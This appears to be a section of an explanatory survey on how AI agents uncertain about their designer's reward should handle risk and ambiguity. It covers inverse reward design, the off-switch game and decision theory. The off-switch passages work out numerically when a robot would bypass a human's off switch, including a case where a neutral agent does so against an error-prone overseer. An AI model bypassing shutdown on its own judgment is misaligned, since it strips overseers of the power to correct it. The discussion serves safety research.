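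In another test, each batch introduced new features, and the agent reached the best behaviour after about 40 updates. While the agent was still very uncertain, the cautious planner's reward varied about half as much across the posterior as the averaging planner's. Of four cautious rules, the mildest, which subtracted the variance once, did best on both reward and certainty. Stronger caution can produce what Liampas calls "blindness to success", where the agent stays in familiar states and ignores its goal.

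Caution in this system affects only how the agent acts. The agent still chooses questions by information gain, so even the worst-case planner keeps learning, whereas pessimism would otherwise make it indifferent to the answers. A program that knew the true reward again simulated all the answers, and Liampas notes that a real person would find it hard to judge a reward function from its weights.

### Asking about possible losses

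*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that chooses its questions pessimistically. The agent learns from demonstrations and adopts the best policy for the most probable reward. It then estimates how much return that policy might lose compared with the best policy for the true reward. It uses value at risk, the level that this loss will stay within with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The agent asks for the right action, or for criticism of its behaviour, where the value at risk is highest, and stops asking when the value at risk falls below a safety threshold.

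Suppose Rob gives A a probability of 0.6. Unclear is the best option under A, the most probable hypothesis, but it loses 4 compared with Sure if B is true. The value at risk at 95% is 4, which exceeds his threshold of 1, so he asks. The maxmin agent didn't ask because its fallback, Sure, had the same worst return with or without an answer. But Sure can also lead to a loss, because Rob gives up 6 by taking it if A is true. An answer removes that loss too, so an agent that is pessimistic about losses has a reason to ask even when its worst return can't improve.

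The stopping rule ignores hypotheses beyond the chosen percentile. If B had a probability of 3%, the value at risk would be zero and Rob would take Unclear without asking, even if he would lose a million points if B were true.

A mentor can also make up for a pessimistic agent's lack of curiosity. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) plans for the worst case but can hand over decisions to a mentor and learn from what happens. The paper proves that the agent will do at least as well as the mentor, so its pessimism does not leave it stuck with a poor fallback. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the probability that it avoids causing unprecedented events can also be made arbitrarily high, even without a mathematical definition of a bad event.

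If Rob's mentor had never driven into lava or picked up a pot of gold, both would be unprecedented for Rob, and the guarantee applies equally to both. He therefore has to rely on the mentor to try new things. The agent is also a theoretical ideal, because the paper has no practical algorithm for it unless it considers only very simple models of the world.

### The off-switch game

A designer can correct a robot by switching it off, as well as by answering its questions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a human. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human's off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off.

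If the human is rational, she allows the action exactly when U is positive. A neutral robot that waits then does better than with its next best choice by

min( E[U given U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U given U < 0] · P(U < 0) )

This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U might have either sign. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note the analogy with Good's theorem, since the robot learns the sign of U from the designer's decision. The gain depends on her decision being linked to U. If she pressed the switch at random, a neutral robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

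Rob's choice between Sure and Unclear is the same game if switching Rob off leaves Alice with 4. Unclear then gives Alice 6 more than switching Rob off under A, and 4 less under B. At even odds the formula gives min(3, 2) = 2, which is the value of a perfect answer in the earlier table.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/h)), where a larger h means more mistakes. With h = 4, Alice stops Unclear 18% of the time when A is true and allows it 27% of the time when B is true. The next table applies each attitude to Alice with and without mistakes. The last column gives the preferred choice when she makes them.

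| Rule | Probability of A | Act at once | Switch off | Wait, rational Alice | Wait, error-prone Alice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5.91 | Wait |
| Risk-averse (u = √) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.66 | 4.87 | Wait |
| Ambiguity-averse (φ = √) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.66 | 5.51 | Wait |
| Neutral | 0.9 | 9 | 4 | 9.4 | 8.31 | Act |
| Risk-averse (u = √) | 0.9 | 8.1 | 4 | 9.28 | 7.85 | Act |
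| Ambiguity-averse (φ = √) | 0.9 | 8.1 | 4 | 9.28 | 8.16 | Wait |
| Maxmin | Either | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.92 | Switch off |

If Alice is rational, Rob's attitude to ambiguity or risk never gives it a reason to bypass the switch. The maxmin agent is indifferent between waiting and switching itself off, for the same reason it saw no point in asking.

Once Alice can make mistakes, the attitudes lead to different choices. At 90% confidence in A, the neutral agent bypasses the switch. Even if Alice tried to stop it, it would still give A a probability of 69% and value Unclear at 6.9, more than the 4 it gets from being off. Good's theorem doesn't apply here because it covers only advice that the agent is free to disregard, and an agent that leaves the switch on has to accept Alice's decision.

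The risk-averse and ambiguity-averse agents both value acting at 8.1, but only the ambiguity-averse agent waits. Alice's mistakes add randomness to the outcome under each hypothesis. The risk-averse agent dislikes that randomness, but the ambiguity-averse agent averages over it and still benefits because Alice narrows the difference between A and B. The ambiguity-averse agent prefers waiting by only a small margin, and it would act too if Alice were less reliable.

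In this example, the maxmin agent never bypasses the switch, but if there is any chance that Alice will allow a bad action, it switches itself off instead of waiting. This keeps her safe from Unclear, but it also means the robot does nothing whenever its plan might be bad and she might be wrong.

None of these attitudes gives Rob a reason to wait for Alice if the action is better than being off under every hypothesis. Suppose Unclear were worth 5 under B. Waiting for an error-prone Alice would then lower Rob's average return under both hypotheses, so he would act at once under any monotone rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where a robot is certain of U, it defers only to a perfectly rational human. They don't think deference is always right. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

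Later papers relax the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates her preferences, and the robot uses a learned model to estimate her utilities from them before deciding whether to defer. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is still uncertain about her utilities. The paper therefore warns against building AI systems on learned models that don't account for uncertainty. It assumes that the human and robot share a known prior, which it describes as unlikely in practice, and leaves open whether designers can choose priors that favour deferring.

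## What if the reward already contains the designer's caution?

The agents in the earlier examples took a reward's numbers at face value and then added caution of their own. But Alice may already have been cautious when she chose the numbers. In that case, an agent that adds more caution may refuse gambles she would want it to take.

### Utility already includes risk aversion

Suppose Alice's utility is the square root of money, and she can choose between a sure 6 and a gamble with equal chances of paying 16 or 1. The gamble's expected utility is ½ · 4 + ½ · 1 = 2.5, and the sure payment's utility is √6 ≈ 2.45, so she narrowly prefers the gamble. She is still risk-averse, because the gamble pays 8.5 on average and she values it at only 6.25.

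Now she gives Rob these utilities as his reward. If he maximises his average reward, he chooses as she would. But if his software also takes the square root of his return, the gamble scores ½ · 2 + ½ · 1 = 1.5 and the sure payment scores √2.45 ≈ 1.57, so he refuses the gamble she would take. He has counted her caution twice. He behaves like someone whose utility is the fourth root of money, and values the gamble the same as a sure payment of about 5.06.

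The reason is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies it to agents that learn from rewards. The theorem uses four conditions on Alice's preferences between gambles: she can compare any two gambles, her preferences never run in a circle, they obey the independence axiom, and they are continuous. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble that gives either A or C is exactly as good as B. Her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function has a higher expectation for whichever gamble she prefers. An agent that has this utility function should therefore maximise the function's plain expectation.

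Continuity also lets us measure the utilities. If a payment of 1 has a utility of 0 and a payment of 16 has a utility of 1, the utility of 6 is the chance of winning 16, and otherwise getting 1, that Alice considers as good as a sure 6. She says 48%, so the utility of 6 is 0.48. Someone who cared only about the average payment would say 33%. Alice's answer is higher because she is risk-averse, so the utility already includes her risk aversion before Rob uses it.

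The theorem determines the utilities only up to a change of zero and unit. Alice could add 100 to each utility and they would still describe the same preferences. Rob, after applying his extra square root, would then prefer the gamble, by 10.124 to 10.122, so his choice depends on a constant that doesn't reflect her preferences.

### Can a reward function express risk aversion?

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility scores a whole history, while the usual reward function scores one step at a time. A reward is called Markovian if it depends only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues show that a Markovian reward can represent Alice's preferences only if those preferences meet a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Without discounting, the condition requires that if Alice has an even chance of two histories, and an extra step will be added to the start of one of them, she doesn't care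 which one it is added to.

A risk-averse Alice cares which history gets the extra step. Suppose her utility is the square root of her total reward, two equally likely histories yield 16 and 1, and the extra step adds 9. Adding the 9 to the richer history gives an expected utility of ½ · √25 + ½ · √1 = 3, and adding it to the poorer one gives ½ · √16 + ½ · √10 ≈ 3.58. The 9 is worth more to her when she has less, but a Markovian reward has to give it the same value in both histories.

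Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general result of this kind. Take two Markovian reward functions with the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and let G₁ and G₂ be the returns they give to a trajectory. If γ is at least 0.5, and both functions put every trajectory in the same order, then

G₁ = b · G₂ + a

for some constant a and some positive b. A risk-averse utility of the return keeps the trajectories in order, since more is still better, but it bends the scale. No Markovian reward can therefore have that utility as its return. Skalse and Abate derive this for exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities, which include the standard risk-averse ones, whenever the original reward is non-trivial. They don't know whether the theorem needs the condition on γ, but in practice γ is usually at least 0.9.

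The theorem also assumes that the two functions agree on every sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, only one route leads to each state, so the state determines everything that happened on the way. Alice can then write any utility of the return as a Markovian reward. Skalse and Abate object that she would need to know the environment in detail, and that the same reward would produce different behaviour in another environment.

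They also require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one. If only the best policy mattered and it always took the same action in the same state, some Markovian reward would make it optimal. For finite environments, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markovian reward can express a task and construct one if it can.

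Alice can get around the obstacle by including Rob's running total in the state. At each step, she rewards him with the utility of the new total minus the utility of the old one. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the final total, apart from a constant. Bowling and colleagues suggest enlarging the state in a similar case. An agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1 itself, and is scored on its expected total minus a multiple of the total's variance. If the multiple is above 2, the best plan is to choose the number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. To do this, the agent must remember the first number.

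Without a running total, Alice might take the square root of each day's earnings, but that would teach Rob a different preference, for steady income. Earning 16 on Monday and nothing on Tuesday would score 4, while earning 8 on each day would score 5.66, even though the total is the same and no chance is involved.

Whether Rob should add risk aversion therefore depends on how Alice made the reward. If she scored final outcomes by her own utility, he should maximise the average. If she awarded points step by step, as in Lavaland, the points probably don't reflect any caution about their total. If she is risk-averse, she would then want him to apply her utility function to that total.

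### Three different things

Alice's risk attitude, her ambiguity attitude and Rob's ignorance of θ are three separate things. Alice may know exactly what she wants even when Rob does not.

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function captures the designer's attitude to risk but not to ambiguity. The independence axiom rules out Ellsberg's choices, so even a perfect utility function cannot make Rob averse to doubt about θ. If he applies a concave φ across reward hypotheses, he adds caution that her utility does not already contain. He may still be more cautious than she would like, because if she treats doubt about θ as an ordinary gamble, she wants φ to be linear.

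Alice can also put ambiguity aversion into a reward by hand. Suppose she thinks an unfamiliar object is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 to her. With φ = √, she values it at 2.5 and writes that number in the proxy. Rob mistakes it for an average and assumes the object is equally likely to be worth 5 or 0. He then applies φ = √ again and values the object at 1.25. If the alternative is a sure 2, he refuses an object that Alice would have taken.

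The mistake is in Rob's model of Alice. If he knew that she lowers the reward for anything she is unsure of, he could infer from the 2.5 that she thought the true reward was equally likely to be 10 or 0. He could then apply φ once and get 2.5, as she intended.

| How Alice made the reward | If Rob applies a concave u to his return | If Rob applies a concave φ across hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| She counted money or points | Adds risk aversion the reward lacks | Adds ambiguity aversion the reward lacks |
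| She used her own utility | Repeats her risk aversion | Adds ambiguity aversion the reward lacks |
| She used her own utility and marked down whatever she was unsure of | Repeats her risk aversion | Repeats her ambiguity aversion |

But marking down individual items cannot reproduce every kind of ambiguity aversion. A maxmin agent values Unclear and Mirror at 0 each, Sure at 4, and a toss between Unclear and Mirror at 5. A single reward function that values both objects below 4 also values the toss below 4, because the toss is worth their average. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a Markovian reward can combine several reward functions only as a weighted sum, so it cannot rank policies by their lowest return unless one of the functions gives the lowest return for every policy. Maxmin caution about θ therefore has to come from the planner.

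### The risk attitude as part of θ

Rob may not know how risk-averse Alice is. He can treat this like any other fact about what she wants and give each reward hypothesis its own utility function u_θ. He then maximises

Σ_θ μ(θ) · φ( E[ u_θ(return) | θ ] )

Suppose he thinks Alice's utility may be money itself, its square root or its fourth root. As before, a payment of 1 has a utility of 0 and a payment of 16 has a utility of 1.

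| Alice's utility | Even gamble between 16 and 1 | Sure 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Square root of money | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Fourth root of money | 0.50 | 0.57 |

If the three are equally likely, a neutral Rob takes the gamble, which averages 0.50 against 0.46 for declining. A maxmin Rob also takes it, because its worst case is 0.50 and the worst case for declining is 0.33. Declining turns out worst if Alice doesn't mind risk, since Rob has then passed up a good gamble, so pessimism about her risk attitude makes him accept the risk.

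This result depends on where we set the zero. If the sure 6 counts as zero under every hypothesis, the gamble is worth 0.17, 0.02 or −0.07, and the maxmin Rob takes the sure payment because the gamble's worst value is negative. Both zeros are equally valid under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so Alice has to choose a reference point for him.

### Learning a risk attitude from behaviour

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the demonstrator maximises average reward. If she is risk-averse, these methods can mistake her caution for a fact about what she values. Suppose Alice, with her square-root utility, turns down the gamble for a sure 7. A method that takes payments of 1 and 7 at face value and assumes she is risk-neutral must conclude that 16 is worth less than 13 to her. This inferred reward contains her caution, so a risk-averse planner that uses it would count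 the caution twice. The inferred reward is also wrong when there is no risk, because it implies that she prefers a sure 14 to a sure 16.

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) infers a person's costs and risk attitude together. Extending a method by Majumdar and others (2017), it assumes that she minimises a coherent risk measure. These measures include the average, CVaR and the worst case. Each one is the highest average cost over some set of probability distributions, so the algorithm looks for the set, and the weights she gives to each kind of cost, that best explain her behaviour.

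Ten people used a driving simulator to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds that car sped up, slowed down or did nothing, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. Singh and colleagues fitted the model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on the next minute. For every participant, its error in predicting the distance between the cars was lower than a risk-neutral model's, by 2.6% to 22.0%.

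The largest improvement was for a driver who kept about six car lengths back. The inferred set put the probability that the leader would brake at roughly 0.5 to 0.85, far above the true 0.3. The risk-neutral model inferred nearly the same cost weights but predicted much less accurately, so the improvement must have come mainly from the risk measure. The risk-sensitive model did worse in some stretches when the cars were far apart, which Singh and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting.

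This approach doesn't show why the driver gave braking so much weight. She may have overestimated how often the leader braked, disliked the risk of a crash or disliked not knowing the odds. Singh and colleagues present it as an advantage that one set can represent both risk aversion and ambiguity aversion. But an agent acting on her behalf needs to know which explanation is right, because it should correct a mistaken belief about braking but respect her dislike of risk. To distinguish the explanations, an experimenter could tell her the probabilities and see whether she still keeps her distance.

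### Imitating someone's caution

An agent can also copy a demonstrator's caution without learning her reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its states and actions from an expert's. This matches how often each state and action occurs, but two policies with the same frequencies can have very different CVaRs. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) proves that if the frequencies differ by δ on a suitable measure of distance, the CVaRs can differ by δ/α or more, which is over three times δ when α = 0.3.

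Their method, RS-GAIL, looks for the lowest average cost among policies whose CVaR is at least as good as the expert's. *RAIL* (2017) had already added CVaR to GAIL, and reported significant improvements on five control tasks. But RAIL compares the agent's risk-adjusted cost with the expert's plain average, so it ignores how cautious the expert was. (BROIL doesn't try to match the demonstrator's risk attitude either.)

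Lacotte and colleagues tested the methods on simulated control tasks with added noise. In one, the agent balanced a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and some pushes had random strength. The next table gives each method's cost (lower is better), with CVaR taken over the worst 30% of runs.

| | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −333 | −296 | −315 | −319 |
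| CVaR | −294 | −109 | −163 | −208 |

GAIL came much closer to the expert on average cost than on CVaR, as the theorem suggests it might. RS-GAIL closed about half of the gap in CVaR. The other results were weaker. None of the methods matched the expert at controlling a pendulum, and on a hopping robot RAIL did marginally better than RS-GAIL on the combination of average cost and CVaR that both were trained to minimise. Lacotte and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage for RS-GAIL only when averaging over the ten best of each run's last 100 policies.

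### One environment is not enough

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the reward is known and infer the utility function that the person applies to her total return. They expect her choices to depend on how much she has already earned. For example, someone with a square-root utility and no money prefers a sure €50 to a 50% chance of €150, but takes the chance once she has €1,000.

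They asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step problem with monetary rewards. Ten gave answers that depended on the money collected so far, which no Markovian policy can reproduce. The sample is small, but a method that assumes a Markovian demonstrator would have misdescribed most of these people.

The same work identifies two limits on what an agent can learn. If the environment has no randomness, every increasing utility function recommends the same policies, so the agent can't learn the person's attitude to risk from her choices. Even with randomness, one environment may leave many utilities that fit her behaviour equally well. Lazzati and Metelli prove that there can be two such utilities that share no optimal policy once the transition probabilities change. Knowing her optimal policies for every possible environment and reward would determine her utility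 uniquely, but nobody can collect that much data.

Their algorithms therefore look for utilities that fit her behaviour across several environments. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) instead gets varied evidence by choosing which questions to ask.

Inverse reward design has the same limitation. If Alice wrote her proxy for a training map without randomness, her choice gives no evidence of her risk attitude, just as it gives no evidence of her view of lava when the map has none.

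### Whose risk attitude should the agent adopt?

Designers, users and regulators may have different attitudes to risk. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma calls choosing whose attitude a machine should follow the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car or a robot nurse makes decisions on behalf of people but is not morally responsible for those decisions, so someone has to decide whose proxy it is. Thoma distinguishes low-level agents, such as individual users, from high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who can control many machines at once.

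If a machine is a proxy for its user, it should reflect considered human judgement about the single choice it faces. People are often risk-averse in such choices, and Thoma argues that this is not always irrational or immoral. The machine should then be risk-averse too, or at least let its user make it so. But a designer or regulator should consider many similar choices together. Thoma argues that from this perspective each machine should be risk-neutral, because their combined result will almost certainly be better.

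Suppose 1,000 users each own a robot and have a fourth-root utility. Each user would prefer a sure 6 to the gamble between 16 and 1. If all the robots take the sure payment, the total is 6,000. If they all gamble independently, the total will be close to 8,500 and almost certainly above 7,500, but about 500 users will get only 1.

Thoma considers two main arguments for siding with the users. If only users can be legally or morally responsible for a machine's actions, it seems unfair to blame them for choices that make sense only across a whole fleet. And companies and governments arguably shouldn't impose one view where reasonable people disagree. Both arguments favour settings that users can change. Against this, Thoma cites Gogoll and Müller's work on self-driving cars, where every owner might choose a selfish setting even though they would all prefer that everyone chose a considerate one.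 Users themselves would then have a reason to accept a mandatory setting.

Thoma's argument is about machines that can assign precise probabilities to outcomes. It does not easily apply to ignorance of θ, because machines with the same reward function are likely to make the same mistake. If one unknown fact about the reward decides all 1,000 gambles, the total is either 16,000 or 1,000. A regulator responsible for the whole fleet therefore faces the single user's gamble on a larger scale, and averaging over many machines gives her no reason to be neutral.

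Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* introduces three OpenAI-funded papers by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán about AI systems that take complex actions with little supervision. The first paper, on the relationship between these systems and their users, compares treating the system as the user's proxy with treating it as an off-the-shelf tool. These two models have different implications for whose attitude to risk the system should follow.

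The second paper is about how developers can protect their interests and meet their obligations when they share responsibility with users and the systems themselves. Developers may face legal, reputational and moral liability if their systems take reckless risks.

The third paper examines how to fit a system to a user's risk attitude through imitation learning, prompting or a model of her preferences. It argues that some ways of eliciting risk attitudes are much more reliable and valid than others. The kind of question the user answers also affects whether the system should add its own caution. If she chooses between gambles with stated odds, the utilities that fit her choices already include her risk aversion. If she only rates outcomes on a scale from one to ten, the ratings may not include it, and a system that maximises the average rating could take gambles she would refuse.

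## Which attitude suits an agent unsure of its designer's intent?

Even if Rob copies Alice's attitude to risk, he still doesn't know how to treat the possibility that he has misunderstood her. Decision theorists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is rational, even for a person choosing for herself. A 2009 special issue of Economics and Philosophy collects several of their positions.

### The case for neutrality

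An agent that obeys Savage's postulates treats doubt about θ like any other doubt. Ellsberg's respondents violated one of these postulates, the sure-thing principle. The principle is hard to reject in the abstract, because it is odd for a payment that two bets have in common to affect which one an agent prefers.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision and avoiding information. Ambiguity-averse versions of Rob have already done both. He finished his half-and-half schedule of Unclear and Mirror only by counting reward he had already earned, and he would give up a point to avoid hearing whether the coin matched the true hypothesis.

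They also complain that the "beliefs" in these theories are not beliefs in the usual sense, because the theories lack a useful account of how to update them. For example, one updating rule raised Rob's probability for A from 0.5 to 0.88 after an irrelevant coin toss.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute Ellsberg's choices to a habit of wariness. The habit is useful in ordinary life, where other people can often manipulate the odds, but people carry it into experiments where it doesn't help. Nobody has manipulated Alice's wishes to work against Rob. His own search for a high proxy score does favor options that the proxy overrates, but the remedy for this optimizer's curse is to lower the estimate, which an ambiguity-neutral agent can do.

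A neutral Rob can therefore still act cautiously, because his prior and Alice's utility can both reflect caution, but he should count her caution only once. The weak point is that he needs a source for his prior.

### No basis for a single prior

In the same issue, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue in *Is it Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that coherence is only part of rationality, and that a rational person should also be able to justify her beliefs. Without relevant information, any single prior is arbitrary, and it can be more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, concede that Bayesian methodology does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

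Rob's beliefs about lava have this problem. Suppose his programmer lists two possible values for a lava cell, +10 and −10, and gives them equal probability. A neutral Rob drives through the lava, because the direct route is 4 points better on average than the detour. If the programmer also lists −20 and splits the probability equally three ways, the direct route becomes about 9 points worse than the detour on average, and Rob takes the detour. Alice's proxy gives no evidence for either list. A maxmin Rob takes the detour with either list, though the longest detour he would accept depends entirely on the worst value listed.

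This is a good argument for giving Rob a set of priors, but a weaker one for pessimism. If A could have any probability from 0.3 to 0.7, Unclear is worth somewhere between 3 and 7, and Rob's ignorance is no more reason to use the 3 than the 7. Preferring the low end requires a further reason, such as a special duty to avoid harm.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi responds to the charge of absurdity by arguing that the odd behaviour reflects basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Siniscalchi explains the refusal of free information as a trade-off between the value of information and the value of commitment. This argument works better for software than for people because a designer can often give a program the power to commit. But the designer must then protect that commitment, a practical burden that doesn't arise with an ambiguity-neutral agent.

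In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories fail to make Ellsberg's choices rational, but proposes that a rational agent should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity. He argues that robust choices depend on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

Minimax regret, an older rule, shows how that can happen. The agent works out the most each option could fall short of the best one available under the same hypothesis, and picks the option for which this shortfall is smallest. If Rob can choose between Sure and Unclear, Sure can fall short by up to 6 and Unclear by up to 4, so he takes Unclear. If Mirror becomes available, Unclear can fall short by up to 10 and Sure still by only 6, so he switches to Sure. Adding Mirror changes his choice between the other two even though he doesn't pick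 Mirror. The advantage of the rule is that his choice no longer depends on where each hypothesis sets its zero.

### When the unknown is another person's wishes

Rob seems to need more caution than Ellsberg's respondents because his mistakes affect Alice, while they were betting for themselves. Several of the reasons people might give for this extra caution change the value of the outcomes rather than the agent's attitude toward risk or ambiguity.

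The best argument for giving Rob a particular attitude is that he acts on Alice's behalf, so he should take the chances she would want him to take. This is hard to apply to ambiguity, because Alice may not find θ ambiguous. If A is true and she knows it, she wants him to take Unclear. Her attitude matters earlier, when she decides what kind of agent to switch on without knowing how well it will understand her. If she knows how often such agents misread people, she faces an ordinary gamble and her risk attitude applies, but if she has no idea how often they do, her ambiguity attitude applies instead.

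Rob may not know either attitude. For risk, Lara Buchak (2017) proposes in *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that someone choosing for a person whose attitude she doesn't know should assume the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude. This gives a proxy a reason for caution that a person choosing for herself lacks. The same default applies to ambiguity only if strong ambiguity aversion is reasonable, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein deny.

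Answerability is mostly a matter of payoffs. Suppose that Rob loses 3 points of Alice's trust when he misreads her, on top of any lost reward. Unclear and Mirror then each return 10 or −3, an average of 3.5. Coin is still worth 5 if she forgives bad luck. A neutral Rob ranks the four options as an ambiguity-averse agent would, but unlike that agent, he gains nothing from tossing a coin between Unclear and Mirror. The same was true when he suspected that unfamiliar objects were worthless.

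Being answerable can also mean having to give reasons. If Alice asks why Rob gave lava even odds of being good, he has no answer. This is the argument of Gilboa and his co-authors again. It supports using a set of priors, but it doesn't determine which of them should guide Rob's choice.

Irreversible harm and the chance to be corrected are best considered together. Suppose Rob works for ten days. Sure is worth 4 a day, and Unclear is worth 10 a day under A and nothing under B. After the first day, Alice will tell him which hypothesis is true. The table shows how his total return depends on what he does on the first day.

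| First day | If A is true | If B is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear, and he can switch later | 100 | 36 | 68 |
| Sure, and he can switch later | 94 | 40 | 67 |
| Unclear, and he can never switch | 100 | 0 | 50 |

A neutral Rob tries Unclear at once if he can undo it, and waits for Alice if he can't, because an irreversible choice would prevent him from acting on what he learns later. Even a risk-neutral planner should count that loss, as the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher pointed out in 1974 when writing about building on wild land.

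If Alice were never coming back, a neutral Rob would commit to Unclear, because 50 is more than the 40 from ten days of Sure. Irreversibility therefore makes him cautious only when he expects to learn something. A designer who can correct her agent gets this caution without making the agent ambiguity-averse. Adding the aversion may even leave her worse off, since a maxmin agent can be indifferent to her answers.

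### Is the worst case a matter of fairness?

The choice between averaging over hypotheses and guarding against the worst one resembles a dispute about justice. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that an impartial person should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in society, and would then favour the arrangement with the highest average utility. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls denied that people behind a "veil of ignorance", who don't know which position they will occupy, have any basis for such probabilities. He argued that they would choose the basic arrangement under which the worst-off do best.

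If we treat each reward hypothesis as a person, the neutral agent corresponds to Harsanyi's observer and the maxmin agent follows Rawls. The smooth model corresponds to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarians add up a concave function of each person's well-being, as the smooth model adds up φ(V_θ(π)).

The formulas match, but much of the moral argument about societies does not carry over to reward hypotheses. The members of a society all exist, so the worst-off person has a complaint even if everyone else is doing well. Only one reward hypothesis is true. If it is A, nobody suffers the return of 0 that Unclear would have had under B, so nobody has a complaint against Rob about that return.

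This also undermines the usual reason for ignoring numbers. A tiny group of very poor people can have an urgent claim because its members are as real as everyone else, but a hypothesis with a probability of 1% most likely describes nobody's wishes.

Coin tosses show the same difference. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued against Harsanyi that when only one of two people can have a good, tossing a coin for it is fairer than simply giving it to one of them. Rob's toss between Unclear and Mirror gives each hypothesis an equal chance, but hypotheses have no claim to fair treatment. The toss has to be justified by its effect on Alice, who gets an average of 5 whichever hypothesis is true.

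Rawls thought maximin was reasonable in situations with three features, not under uncertainty in general: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, she cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and the alternatives have outcomes she could hardly accept. Rob may well meet the first condition, but the other two depend on the payoffs. Suppose Alice valued each point above 4 at only a tenth of a point. Unclear would then be worth 4.6 or 0, an average of 2.3, and a neutral Rob would also choose Sure.

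The comparison with justice applies literally when the hypotheses describe real people. If half of a language model's users like a response and half find it worthless, the dissatisfied half are real people whom the response fails. A concave φ across users then reflects a view about fairness, whereas a concave φ across guesses about a single designer reflects an attitude to ignorance. A developer has no particular reason to give φ the same shape in both cases.

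### The parallel with moral uncertainty

Someone unsure which moral theory is correct is in a position closer to Rob's, because at most one of the conflicting theories can be true. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, at least when the theories' scales are comparable. This means scoring each option by every theory, weighting the scores by how credible the theories are, and choosing the option with the highest average. The neutral Rob treats reward hypotheses the same way, which also assumes that a point means the same thing under each one.

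Averaging over theories allows one with a tiny probability and enormous stakes to determine the agent's choice. Taking the worst case doesn't prevent this. A cap on each theory's weight, like CVaR's, works better, as it did for far-fetched reward hypotheses.

Whether to be risk-averse about moral value is a separate dispute. Michael Zhao, in *Ignore risk; Maximize expected moral value* (2023), thinks the usual arguments for maximising expected value don't rule out risk aversion, and offers a different one. Zhao argues that each decision belongs to a long series, and that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value throughout the series. Zhao concludes that we should do so in each choice.

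Suppose Rob faces 100 choices between Sure and an object like Unclear, and an independent fact about Alice determines the object's value in each. Always taking Sure yields 400, while always taking the object yields 500 on average and at least 400 about 98% of the time. But if one fact determines the value in all 100 choices, the series is as risky as a single choice, as with Thoma's fleet of machines. Repeated choices therefore give Rob little reason to be neutral about a basic misunderstanding of what Alice wants, unless she corrects him along the way.

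Zhao's argument has exceptions even when the choices are independent. For an agent with an exponential utility function, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up. With the utility −exp(−x/5), each object is worth 2.83 and a hundred of them are worth 283, so the agent prefers 400 for certain.

### Risk aversion as insurance against misalignment

Exponential utility is also called constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, because an agent with it accepts the same gambles however rich it is. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to have approximately this attitude to their own resources, such as money and computing power. They see this as a backup in case an AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend.

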